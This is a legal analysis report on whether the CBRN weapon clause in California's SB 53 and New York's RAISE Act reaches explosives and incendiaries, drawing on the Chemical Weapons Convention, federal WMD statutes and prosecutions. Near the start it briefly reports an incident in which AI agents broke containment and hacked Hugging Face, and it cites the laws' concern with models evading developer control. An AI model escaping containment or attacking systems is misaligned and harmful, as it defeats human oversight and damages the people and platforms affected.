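# Does "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon" in California's and New York's AI laws cover explosives and incendiaries?

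## The weapon clause in California's and New York's AI laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are state laws on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Both require developers to disclose how they manage "catastrophic risk", which they define partly by whether a model could give "expert-level assistance" with the "creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon". This report calls that wording, which is the same in both laws, the weapon clause. It appears in section 22757.11(c)(1)(A) of California's Business and Professions Code and section 1420(3)(a)(i) of New York's General Business Law.

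Neither legislature defined the kinds of weapon it listed. This hardly matters for nerve gas or an atomic bomb, but it leaves unclear whether a large conventional bomb is a "chemical" weapon. Such a bomb may contain nothing toxic or radioactive, but its explosive is a chemical and explodes by a chemical reaction. If a frontier model, one of the very large general-purpose models that these laws regulate, gives a user expert help with this kind of bomb, it is unclear whether the weapon clause applies. The same doubt arises for incendiary weapons, which do their damage by fire.

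Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported the state's view that SB 53's reporting threshold did not cover an incident in which OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The hack did not involve weapons, but it shows how the law's wording can exclude a serious event.

### The elements of the clause

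The weapon clause is one branch of a longer definition. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will contribute materially to very large harm from a single incident. Developing, storing, using and deploying the model all count as handling it. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

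- giving the help with weapons that the weapon clause describes;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The incident must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Intangible property counts, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not.

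Conventional weapons can also meet this threshold. The truck bomb that destroyed the federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 killed 168 people, while the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway that year killed fewer than 20, although it injured many more. If the definition excludes conventional bombs, it must do so through its wording about weapons.

"Expert-level assistance" describes the quality of the help, but neither legislature said how to measure it. The natural reading is help as good as a specialist could give. It could also mean help that lets a novice perform like a specialist. A separate exclusion covers information that is already public in much the same form.

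The word "release" in "creation or release" is at most a weak hint that the drafters had spreading substances in mind. It suits a gas, a germ or radioactive dust better than a bomb, which people more often speak of detonating. But nuclear weapons also detonate, and they are on the list, and air crews do speak of releasing bombs. Either creation or release is enough to meet the clause, and "creation" fits a bomb well.

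A biological weapon uses disease-causing organisms or the toxins that living things produce. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and a nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. A bomb filled only with ordinary explosive is none of these, so the remaining question is whether "chemical" is broad enough to cover it.

The other two branches of the definition concern a model that acts without oversight or escapes control. Neither fits well when a model answers questions and a person builds and plants such a bomb. The definition therefore covers that kind of help only through the weapon clause, if at all.

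### The missing definition

California's SB 53 defines twelve terms in its main chapter, and New York's RAISE Act defines the same twelve plus four administrative ones, such as "superintendent". Neither list includes "weapon", "chemical", "biological", "radiological" or "nuclear". The Acts also don't refer to an outside source for these words, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, the main treaty on chemical weapons, or the federal weapons statutes. Neither Act uses the phrase "weapon of mass destruction", which several federal and state laws define.

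For the branch on unsupervised conduct, the drafters borrowed from criminal law. The test is whether a human who did the same thing would have committed murder, assault, extortion or theft, and a court can look up the definitions of those crimes. The drafters gave no equivalent source for defining the weapons in the weapon clause, and the comparison makes that omission more noticeable.

The legislative findings, the introductory passages in which lawmakers explain their reasons, do not clarify whether the clause covers explosives and incendiaries, since neither state's findings mention them. The California Legislature gave AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of its concerns. The matching finding in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that became the final RAISE Act, refers to catastrophic risks without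 giving examples.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This annual review does not extend to the weapon clause. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also leaves the clause out of its headline recommendations, which propose state safety standards, independent testing, emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI systems that design their own successors. New York gave a state office general power to make rules under the RAISE Act, so that office may be able to define the terms of the Act's weapon clause.

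The undefined words also appear in California's whistleblower law. SB 53 added a whistleblower chapter to the state's Labor Code, and section 1107 repeats the weapon clause word for word. The chapter protects frontier developers' employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them, among other cases, when they have reasonable cause to believe their disclosure reveals a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

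The Labor Code version refers to a "foundation model" where the main chapter has "frontier model". A foundation model can be any size, as long as the developer trained it on broad data, designed it for general output and made it adaptable to many tasks. The employer must still be a frontier developer, but the employee's concern can be about one of its smaller models.

If an employee finds that a model gives excellent advice on truck bombs, whether this part of the chapter protects a report about it may depend on what "chemical" means, and the employee has to decide whether to report before any court has ruled. California's general whistleblower law still applies alongside the chapter, so the employee has some protection. New York's Act has no counterpart to the chapter's whistleblower protections, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's comparison of the two Acts, *New York Amends the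 RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

### Which developers the laws cover, and from when

Both laws set the same size thresholds. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or begun to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have the heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

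The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State, and it exempts accredited New York colleges and universities for academic research on AI. SB 53 has no such territorial limit and no academic exemption. Morrison Foerster infers that it may reach developers outside California.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) credit it in *Trust but Verify* with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

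The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes how New York enacted its law in two steps. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025, having negotiated changes that the legislature would pass later as a "chapter amendment". She signed that amendment on 27 March 2026, and it replaced the first version's operative text with text much closer to California's. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large frontier developers must register with the state by that date.

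The New York text circulates under two bill numbers. The Senate bill, S8828, became law as chapter 96 of 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reproduces the Assembly version, A9449. Both bills carry the drafting number LBD00047-16-6, and their definitions match word for word, including the weapon clause, so quoting the clause from either bill gives the enacted wording.

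### How poisons, explosives and fire weapons do harm

The word "chemical" is hard to interpret here because chemical weapons, explosives and incendiaries all work through chemical reactions. They differ in where those reactions happen.

A toxic agent is a poison that harms through chemical reactions inside the victim's body. Chlorine damages the lungs, and nerve agents disable an enzyme that the body needs to switch off signals between nerves and muscles. A toxic attack can kill everyone in a building without damaging the building.

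A high explosive detonates, meaning that a reaction runs through it faster than sound and turns it almost instantly into hot gas under very high pressure. The gas drives out a blast wave, which throws fragments and can bring down walls. The reaction is over before anything reaches the victim, and the injuries come mainly from pressure, falling masonry and flying debris, such as steel fragments, which do the same damage whatever propelled them.

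An incendiary weapon sets fires or causes burns with the intense heat of combustion or another chemical reaction. Here too the reaction mostly takes place outside the body, although burning material can stick to skin and keep reacting there.

The categories overlap somewhat. Explosions give off noxious fumes, smoke from a fire can kill more people than the flames, and a bomb can carry a toxic or radioactive filling. But the main ways these weapons injure people are distinct, so whether explosives and incendiaries count as chemical weapons depends on what "chemical" describes. They count if it refers to the source of a weapon's energy, but not if it refers to how the weapon injures people.

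Emergency planners and armed forces use "CBRN" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and "CBRNE" when they include explosives, often qualified as "high-yield". They added the "E" because they did not think that the "C" already covered explosives. The weapon clause lists only the four CBRN categories, in their usual order. However, neither Act uses either abbreviation, so this usage is evidence of how specialists talk and not a definition that the legislatures adopted.

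### The narrow and the broad reading

On the narrow reading, the weapon clause covers only the four named kinds of weapon, and "chemical weapon" has its familiar meaning of a weapon that poisons. The clause then excludes conventional bombs and firebombs, however large they are and however expert the model's help. This reading matches the way most people use the phrase, and it gives each of the four adjectives a separate meaning. Awkwardly, it also means the clause can cover a plot that uses gas but not one that uses explosives, even if both have the same expected death toll and the same quality of help from the same model.

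The broad reading extends the clause to conventional explosives, incendiaries or both. The first of two arguments for it is that, literally, a device that does its damage through a chemical reaction is a chemical weapon. But that argument would also cover a rifle, because the propellant in its cartridge burns, and hardly anyone would call a rifle a chemical weapon. The casualty threshold would keep most shootings out of the definition, but it would not make "chemical weapon" a more natural description of a rifle.

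The other reading treats the four adjectives as shorthand for weapons of mass destruction, a category that some American statutes define broadly enough to include ordinary bombs. This reading fits the definition's concern with mass casualties, but it relies on a term that both legislatures left out.

A developer can leave conventional explosives out of its assessments of catastrophic risk under the weapon clause if the narrow reading is correct. If the broad reading is correct, omitting them leaves a gap in the work that both laws require the developer to describe publicly.

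## The Chemical Weapons Convention's test of toxicity

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, almost every country has promised never to make, hold or use chemical weapons. The treaty opened for signature in January 1993, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague oversees it. Neither AI law cites the treaty, but it is the obvious place to look for the meaning of "chemical weapon" because federal criminal law and New York's criminal code both copy its definition. That definition depends on how a weapon injures people, not on where its energy comes from, so it supports the narrow reading.

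According to the US government's commentary on the treaty, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the ban also covers civil wars, purely domestic conflicts and state-sponsored terrorism. The treaty also forbids a country to help a company or an individual do what the country itself may not do. Its definition of a chemical weapon therefore has to work outside the battlefield, as it would have to in the AI laws.

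### The three parts of Article II

Article II of the treaty, which the OPCW publishes in full, names three things that are chemical weapons, "together or separately":

- toxic chemicals and their precursors, unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose;
- munitions and devices specifically designed to kill or harm through the toxic properties of those chemicals, which they release when someone uses them;
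- equipment specifically designed for use directly in connection with such munitions and devices.

Because of the words "together or separately", each item counts on its own. A drum of nerve agent is a chemical weapon even before anyone loads the agent into a shell, and an empty spray tank is one too if its makers designed it to spread the agent.

The wording on munitions and equipment is much narrower than that on chemicals. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* reads "directly" as "solely", so guns and aircraft that can deliver gas but also have ordinary uses fall outside the definition. So does a shell that can carry either smoke or a poison, unless its makers designed it specifically to kill by releasing the poison.

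A precursor is any reactant that takes part, at any stage, in producing a toxic chemical. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause "death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals" through its "chemical action on life processes". That last phrase is mainly what separates poisons from bombs, because it requires the relevant reaction to happen inside a living body.

Weapons that cause similar injuries can be classified differently under this test. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* describes the wounds from sulfur mustard, a blister agent, as resembling severe burns. Mustard causes these wounds by poisoning cells, so it is a toxic chemical. A flame burns skin with heat, which is not a chemical action on a life process. Similarly, hydrogen cyanide suffocates people by stopping their cells from using oxygen, while a bomb may suffocate people by burying them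 under a building.

The definition of a toxic chemical is otherwise very broad. It sets no minimum potency and covers both natural and synthetic substances, so it includes ricin from castor beans as well as synthetic nerve agents. Temporary incapacitation is enough, so tear gas counts. The word "can" refers to what a chemical is capable of doing, not to what anyone plans to do with it. Bleach, petrol and many medicines would therefore qualify as toxic chemicals, and they would be chemical weapons if toxicity were the whole test.

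### The general purpose criterion

The treaty avoids that result by making purpose decisive. Lawyers and diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on a website about chemical and biological weapons, stresses that prohibition is the default: a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless the holder's purpose is one of four that the treaty permits. These are:

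- peaceful purposes, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including the control of riots at home.

Drafted this way, the rule covers poisons nobody has invented yet, which a list of banned substances would miss.

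A stated purpose is easy to fake, so the types and quantities of the chemical must also fit it. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* gives the example of using nerve gas to capture escaped prisoners. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but nerve gas is not a suitable type of chemical for it. Quantity is a similar check, since a waterworks can explain a large stock of chlorine far more easily than a household can.

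Of the exceptions, the military one matters most for explosives. Armed forces keep many toxic substances for purposes other than poisoning people, such as the fuels, lubricants and cleaners mentioned in the commentary. Explosives also fit the exception, because armies use them for their energy and they would be just as useful if they were not toxic.

One practical way to apply the test is to imagine the weapon with a filling that is identical except that it isn't toxic. A mustard shell would then be nearly useless, while a high-explosive shell would work exactly as before. This is why countries could join the treaty without giving up their conventional bombs, shells and missiles. Napalm is excepted for the same reason, but white phosphorus needs closer analysis because it is both incendiary and poisonous.

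### The Schedules

The treaty has an annex with three lists of chemicals, called the Schedules. They are used for verification and determine which chemicals countries must report and which factories inspectors may visit. According to a sentence reproduced in the OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", though readers sometimes mistake them for one.

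The Convention arranges the lists by risk and commercial usefulness. Schedule 1 holds agents such as sarin, which have little or no peaceful use, and Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry may make in large quantities, with Schedule 2 in between. Schedule 3 includes phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which armies used as weapons in the First World War.

The US commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, predicted that most countries would look mainly to the Schedules when deciding what counts as a chemical weapon, and The Trench describes Russia as tending to emphasise the Schedules over the general purpose criterion. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing its model only for help with scheduled chemicals, which would miss some real chemical weapons, including chlorine.

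This also means that an explosive's absence from the Schedules doesn't settle whether it is a chemical weapon. TNT is not listed, but neither is chlorine, which can be used as a chemical weapon.

### Chlorine

Chlorine is an ordinary product that becomes a weapon when it is intended for use as one. According to The Trench, industry makes and uses more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, which would be too much for inspection to be workable. The treaty's negotiators also did not expect anyone to choose it as a weapon again after the First World War.

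Chlorine is a toxic chemical under Article II because it damages the lungs. A company that holds it for treating water or making plastics has a peaceful purpose, so its chlorine is not a chemical weapon. If someone takes a cylinder from that company and releases the gas in a crowded station, the purpose is no longer a permitted one, and the same chemical is now a chemical weapon.

The OPCW has applied this reasoning to an attack in the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, which its investigators examined in OPCW (2026). According to the EEAS's *Syria* (2026), a statement by the European Union's diplomatic service, the investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a military helicopter released a cylinder of chlorine, which injured 35 named people and affected dozens more.

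In a March correction to the report, the investigators noted that industrial gas cylinders are "intended for multiple uses" (OPCW, 2026). An unmodified cylinder might therefore not meet Article II's definition of a munition, since its makers did not design it specifically to hurt people. The chlorine inside is still a chemical weapon by itself once someone intends to poison people with it.

### TNT

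TNT is poisonous. In the First World War, it turned munitions workers' skin yellow, damaged their livers and killed some of them. Those deaths came from chemical action on life processes, so TNT meets the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical. Meeting that definition does not by itself make a TNT bomb a chemical weapon.

The later steps of the test exclude an army's TNT bomb. The army's purpose is military, has no connection with chemical weapons and does not depend on TNT's toxicity, so the exception applies. The quantity and type of explosive fit that purpose. The bomb also falls outside the part on munitions, because its designers meant it to kill by blast and fragments. Its detonation gives off poisonous gases such as carbon monoxide, but these are a by-product, and the treaty covers only devices "specifically designed" to harm through toxicity.

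The exceptions may not cover a terrorist's TNT bomb. Terrorism is not a peaceful, protective, or law enforcement purpose, and it is doubtful that it is a "military" one. If none of the four exceptions applies, prohibition is the default, and on a strictly literal reading the TNT would be a chemical weapon even though nobody meant to poison anyone. This is probably the best textual argument that the treaty's definition covers conventional explosives.

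The argument is still weak. Lead is toxic too, so the same logic would make a murderer's lead bullets chemical weapons. It would also make the explosive in a bomb a chemical weapon, but not the bomb built around it. And it would treat a TNT bomb differently from an equally deadly bomb with a less poisonous explosive, although both kill in the same way.

The more sensible reading of the treaty is that a toxic chemical becomes a weapon when someone means to exploit its toxicity. The OPCW, which administers the treaty, likewise describes a chemical weapon as a chemical that someone uses to intentionally kill or injure through its toxicity. On this reading, a TNT bomb is not a chemical weapon, whoever plants it, because it is meant to do harm by its blast.

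### The United Nations report of 1969

The distinction between poisons and explosives is older than the treaty. In 1968 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General, U Thant, for a report on chemical and biological weapons. He appointed fourteen experts from both sides of the Cold War, who unanimously agreed on the text of the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969).

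The experts defined chemical agents of warfare as substances that an attacker might use for their "direct toxic effects" on people, animals and plants. (The later treaty leaves out plants.) They excluded incendiary substances, in which they included napalm and smoke, because these are useful in war for causing fire, a temporary lack of air and reduced visibility. The experts thought them "better classified with high explosives".

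The experts mentioned high explosives in that passage only as a comparison. They took for granted that explosives were not chemical weapons, and used this to explain how napalm should be classified.

The United Nations' *Chemical weapons* quotes another passage, which sets chemical and biological weapons apart because they "exercise their effects solely on living matter". "Solely" exaggerates slightly, since chlorine also corrodes metal, but the passage describes the contrast with a large bomb well enough.

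The report is limited evidence about the weapon clause, because the experts were setting the scope of their own study, not writing law, and they finished more than half a century before either AI law existed. It does show that specialists have long used the phrase in the narrow sense.

The Nautilus Institute's *Chemical Weapons in the Asia-Pacific* uses a looser term, "weaponized chemicals," and counts gunpowder and explosives among history's examples, along with poisons, napalm and Greek fire, an ancient incendiary mixture. But that passage surveys how people have used chemicals in war, and the two legislatures chose a different phrase.

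### The copy in federal criminal law

A treaty binds governments, so Congress needed a statute to apply the ban to individuals. In 1998 it passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which added a chapter to the federal criminal code, now published in the United States Code as *Chemical Weapons* (2011). Section 229 makes it a crime for any person to knowingly develop, acquire, possess, use or threaten to use a chemical weapon, or to assist someone else in doing so. The sentence can be any term of years, or life imprisonment or death if someone dies as a result of the crime.

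The definitions in section 229F repeat the three parts of Article II almost word for word, and the definition of "toxic chemical" has the same key phrase about chemical action on life processes. A California or New York court that wanted an American source for the treaty's test could use this section.

The federal version departs from the treaty in several places:

- The military exception covers only military purposes "of the United States".
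- Under the treaty, an exempt military purpose must be unconnected with chemical weapons *and* independent of toxicity. Section 229F has "or" where the treaty has "and".
- Law enforcement expressly includes capital punishment, which the treaty does not mention.
- Section 229C exempts personal self-defence devices, such as pepper spray.

The "or" looks like a drafting error, because the same Act of 1998 put parallel definitions into another part of federal law, the United States Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, where the exception uses "and". Taken literally, "or" would exempt a US military purpose that met only one of the two conditions. An ordinary American bomb meets both, so the exception covers it under either wording.

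The words "of the United States" matter more, because they make it easier to argue than it is under the treaty that a terrorist's TNT bomb is a chemical weapon. Whether terrorism is a "military" purpose is at least arguable under Article II, but the exception in section 229F covers only military purposes of the United States, which a private bomber does not have. A prosecutor could therefore argue that TNT is a toxic chemical, that none of the exceptions applies, and that the bomber possesses a chemical weapon. The objections to reading the treaty literally apply here too, including the one about lead bullets, and the Supreme Court declined in *Bond v. United States* to read section 229 as widely as its words allow.

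Federal prosecutors have applied the statute to everyday chemicals used as poisons. In one case, a man spread liquid mercury at the Albany Medical Center four times because he was angry about his care and his bills. He pleaded guilty to using a chemical weapon, even though mercury, like chlorine, is not on the Schedules. The federal appeals court in New York agreed that section 229 covered an attempt to frighten patients away with a dangerous chemical, according to Justia's *United States v. Kimber, No. 13-3661 (2d Cir. 2015)*.

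The case of Todd Fries, a businessman in Tucson, Arizona, is closer to the problem of explosives because he had both chemical and explosive devices. In 2009 he set off two chlorine devices at the home of former clients he had a billing dispute with, and the cloud forced a neighbourhood to evacuate. When FBI agents searched Fries's home in 2011, they found 24 explosive devices, three of which had added material to produce fragments.

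Prosecutors treated the two discoveries as different crimes, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona's *Former Tucson Business Man Sentenced To Additional Time* (2013). They charged him with possessing and using a chemical weapon because of the chlorine, and he received 151 months in prison for that and for lying to the FBI. The explosives led to a charge of possessing unregistered destructive devices, for which he received 60 months, 20 of which were added to his earlier sentence.

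An appeals court upheld the chemical weapon conviction. According to Justia's *United States v. Fries, No. 13-10116 (9th Cir. 2015)*, the judges distinguished the case from *Bond* because the chlorine could have severely harmed many people. They did not have to decide whether the explosive devices were chemical weapons, because prosecutors had not charged them as such. Prosecutors used the chemical weapons statute for the devices that harmed people with gas, and charged the explosives under the separate law on destructive devices, which covers bombs whether or not they contain anything toxic. That choice matches the treaty's test, but it is not a ruling, and prosecutors have little reason to try a strained charge when an easier one is available.

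## Federal definitions of weapons of mass destruction, with and without explosives

Some federal statutes define weapons of mass destruction (WMD) to include ordinary bombs, and others do not. One argument for reading the weapon clause broadly treats "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear" as shorthand for WMD. If that is right, a court could look to a federal statute under which even a pipe bomb qualifies. But the federal definitions conflict with each other, and the ones that cover explosives list them separately rather than treating them as chemical weapons.

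### The four categories in section 2332a

The main criminal statute, which Congress passed in September 1994, is section 2332a of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It criminalizes using a WMD without lawful authority, or threatening, attempting or conspiring to use one. The sentence can be any term of years or life, or death if the attack kills someone.

Subsection (c)(2) lists four categories of weapon, and a weapon needs to fit only one of them:

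- any "destructive device", a term that Congress took from section 921 of the same title;
- any weapon designed or intended to kill or seriously injure through the "release, dissemination, or impact of toxic or poisonous chemicals, or their precursors";
- any weapon involving a biological agent, a toxin or a vector, meaning something that carries the agent or toxin to its victim;
- any weapon designed to release radiation or radioactivity at a level dangerous to human life.

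Nuclear weapons have no separate category, but they fit the radiation category because they are designed to release dangerous radiation. Conventional explosives are covered as destructive devices.

The chemical category works much like the Chemical Weapons Convention's test. A weapon qualifies only if its designer or user means it to kill or injure *through* a toxic chemical, so merely containing one is not enough. This avoids most of the problem that TNT raises under section 229F, the federal copy of the treaty's definition, because a person who fills a truck with explosives means to kill with the blast.

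"Impact" is the only awkward word in the list. Congress can't have meant it to make every shooting with lead ammunition a WMD attack, though a very literal reader could say it does, because lead is toxic and a lead bullet kills by impact. The rest of the list is a good reason to reject that reading. If hitting or blasting people with a toxic substance were enough, the chemical category would include many of the bombs and shells that Congress had already covered as destructive devices.

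In the 1994 version, the chemical category covered only "poison gas". Congress replaced that phrase with the present wording in April 1996, a year after the Oklahoma City bombing, extending the category to poisonous liquids and solids. Congress did not need to add explosives, because the statute had covered them in a separate category from the start.

The radiation category is narrower than the chemical one in that the weapon must be *designed* to release radiation. A radioactive source made for a hospital might not qualify, even if a thief intends to use it as a weapon. Congress addressed this in 2004 by adding section 2332h, on radiological dispersal devices. The section now covers weapons "designed or intended" to release dangerous radiation, and other objects that someone intends to use that way. It also covers making and possessing them, while section 2332a is limited to use, threats,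 attempts and conspiracies. The minimum sentence under section 2332h is 25 years, rising to 30 if the offender uses the device or threatens to, and to life if someone dies.

The same 2004 Act created an offence, in section 2332g, for explosive or incendiary missiles that can home in on aircraft. The penalties are the same as for the radiological weapon offence, so Congress apparently thought the two crimes about equally serious. But it put them in separate sections, and defined one weapon by its radiation and the other by its explosive or incendiary nature and its guidance system.

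### What counts as a destructive device

Section 2332a covers bombs as "destructive devices", a category taken from gun control law. Section 921, which defines terms for a chapter on firearms that dates from 1968, classifies a destructive device as a kind of "firearm". The federal law that taxes firearms has a nearly identical list of destructive devices. Prosecutors used the destructive device category for the explosives in Todd Fries's home in Tucson and charged the chlorine as a chemical weapon.

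Under section 921(a)(4) of the U.S. Code, a destructive device includes any "explosive, incendiary, or poison gas" weapon of these types:

- a bomb, grenade or mine of any size;
- a rocket with more than four ounces (about 113 grams) of propellant;
- a missile with an explosive or incendiary charge of more than a quarter of an ounce (about 7 grams);
- any similar device.

The definition also covers guns with a bore wider than half an inch (12.7 millimetres), except shotguns that the Attorney General finds particularly suitable for sport. It includes sets of parts that are designed or intended for making one of these weapons and can be readily assembled into one.

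None of these limits depends on how many people the weapon could kill. A hand grenade is a destructive device, so it is also a weapon of mass destruction under section 2332a.

An ordinary rifle fires its bullet by burning a chemical propellant, but it is not a destructive device because its bore is too narrow. So even the broadest federal definition is narrower than the literal reading of "chemical weapon" as any weapon powered by a chemical reaction.

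Purpose matters under section 921 as it does under the treaty, but the test is mostly whether the device is a weapon at all, rather than whether someone means to poison people. Section 921 excludes any device that was neither designed nor redesigned for use as a weapon, along with flares, fireworks and devices for throwing a line to a ship. A charge made for blasting rock in a quarry is therefore not a destructive device.

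"Explosive", "incendiary" and "poison gas" are alternatives in this list. A bomb that spreads poison gas fits both the destructive-device and chemical categories of section 2332a, while a bomb that contains only explosive fits just the destructive-device category.

### Bombings prosecuted as WMD attacks

Section 2332a had been law for seven months when Timothy McVeigh's truck bomb destroyed the federal building in Oklahoma City. The indictment charged McVeigh and an accomplice, Terry Nichols, with eleven counts, according to the Tenth Circuit (1998), the federal appeals court that upheld McVeigh's conviction and death sentence. Eight counts were for first-degree murder, and the other three were for destruction by explosives, using a weapon of mass destruction, and conspiring to use one.

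McVeigh's jury found him guilty on every count, according to the sentencing transcript on the website Famous Trials. Judge Porfilio, who wrote the opinion in Nichols's appeal, notes that Nichols's jury convicted him of conspiring to use a weapon of mass destruction but acquitted him of using one. The jury also acquitted him of destruction by explosives and of murder, but convicted him of involuntary manslaughter.

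The version of section 2332a in force in 1995 covered destructive devices, poison gas, disease organisms and radiation. McVeigh's bomb was a weapon of mass destruction because, as an explosive bomb, it was a destructive device. The prosecution did not need to argue that it was a chemical weapon.

Under federal law, a weapon of mass destruction can be as small as a rocket-propelled grenade (RPG), which one person can carry and fire from the shoulder. In 2013 the FBI arrested Eric Harroun, an American army veteran who had gone to fight in Syria's civil war, and he was charged with conspiring to use a weapon of mass destruction. The Los Angeles Times' *Army veteran charged with conspiring to use WMD* (2013) reports that he was accused of fighting against the Syrian government in an "RPG Team" of the al-Nusrah Front, a group linked to al-Qaeda.

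The Justice Department obtained an indictment of Harroun for conspiring to use a weapon of mass destruction, on the basis that a rocket-propelled grenade and a grenade were destructive devices under section 921. Its announcement also mentioned a sniper rifle and an AK-47-style machine gun among the weapons Harroun had allegedly carried and used, but the WMD charge named only the grenades.

Harroun's case is weaker authority than McVeigh's because an indictment is only an accusation. But the charge follows the statute's wording closely, and it is hard to see how a working grenade could fall outside it. Reading this definition into the AI laws would therefore bring in weapons that almost nobody would call catastrophic. Only the laws' own threshold for casualties and damage would then distinguish a grenade from a truck bomb.

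### The exception for chemical weapons, 1998 to 2004

For six years, section 2332a covered bombs but not chemical weapons. The Act of October 1998 that created section 229 also amended section 2332a to cover a weapon of mass destruction "other than a chemical weapon" as section 229F defines that term. It changed the heading of section 2332a to "Use of certain weapons of mass destruction".

Congress left destructive devices in the list, so an explosive bomb could still be a weapon of mass destruction in those years. Keeping those devices in the list would make little sense if explosive bombs were also chemical weapons, because the exception would then have removed most bombs from the offence.

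This is good but not quite conclusive evidence that section 229F doesn't turn a terrorist's TNT bomb into a chemical weapon. On the most literal reading of section 229F, the TNT is a chemical weapon but the bomb around it is not, so someone could argue that the exception excludes only the TNT. But anyone who argued this would concede that the bomb is not a chemical weapon, which is the main point the narrow reading depends on.

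Congress deleted the exception in December 2004, along with the word "certain" in the heading. Prosecutors can now charge a poison attack under either section if it meets the requirements of both. The deletion did not change either definition, so it does not suggest that Congress had begun to see explosives as chemical weapons.

### Laws that name explosives separately

Section 842(p) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code resembles the weapon clause more closely than section 2332a does, because it covers helping others with weapons, while section 2332a covers the attack itself. Section 842(p) makes it a crime to teach or demonstrate how to make or use "an explosive, a destructive device, or a weapon of mass destruction", or to distribute information about doing so. The offender must either intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or know that a particular recipient intends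 to use it for one.

This offence dates back to the Oklahoma City bombing. Within hours, someone had posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on teaching people to make "explosive materials", and the Senate approved it in 1995. House and Senate negotiators replaced the ban with a Justice Department study, partly because of concerns about free speech. A modified version passed in 1999, attached to a bill for the relief of the Kerr-McGee Corporation. By then Congress had expanded the ban to cover destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction as well.

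When Congress wrote a law about instructions for building dangerous weapons, it named explosives. A state legislature that wanted to cover AI help with explosives could have done the same. The weapon clause doesn't mention them, which somewhat supports the narrow reading.

But section 842(p) is poor evidence that its three terms exclude each other. It borrows the definition of each term, and the WMD definition, from section 2332a, already includes destructive devices. The Congressional Research Service notes that the three definitions overlap. Firebombs, for example, meet the definition of "explosive" and are also destructive devices, which makes them weapons of mass destruction too. Congress was evidently willing to name the same weapon three times to make sure it was covered. A defender of the broad reading can fairly reply that a missing word proves little when drafters repeat themselves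 this much.

A firebomb can be an explosive, a destructive device and a weapon of mass destruction under section 842(p), but nothing in those three definitions makes it a chemical weapon.

Section 2332f, which Congress passed in 2002 to carry out a treaty on terrorist bombings, separates explosives from other weapons more clearly, with one definition for "explosive" and another for "other lethal device". The second definition covers weapons that kill, injure or do substantial damage through toxic chemicals, biological agents, toxins or radiation, so it closely matches the list in the weapon clause.

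### Conflicting definitions

Outside the criminal code, definitions of WMD vary even more. In *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"* (2012), W. Seth Carus of the National Defense University found more than 50 official definitions and sorted them into six families. The narrowest family covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Others add radiological weapons, or both radiological weapons and high explosives, and some require that the weapon be able to cause mass casualties or mass destruction. The broadest also includes other means of causing massive disruption, such as cyberattacks.

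These five definitions show how much the treatment of explosives varies:

| Definition | Conventional explosives | Amount of harm required |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations commission (1948) | Excluded | None for the named kinds; future weapons must be comparably destructive |
| Section 2332a of Title 18 (1994) | Included, as destructive devices | None |
| Section 2302 of Title 50 (1996) | Excluded | Death or serious injury to a "significant number of people" |
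| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, as amended (2008) | Included | Ability or intention to cause a "mass casualty incident" |
| US Department of Defense (since 2009) | Excluded | High order of destruction, or mass casualties |

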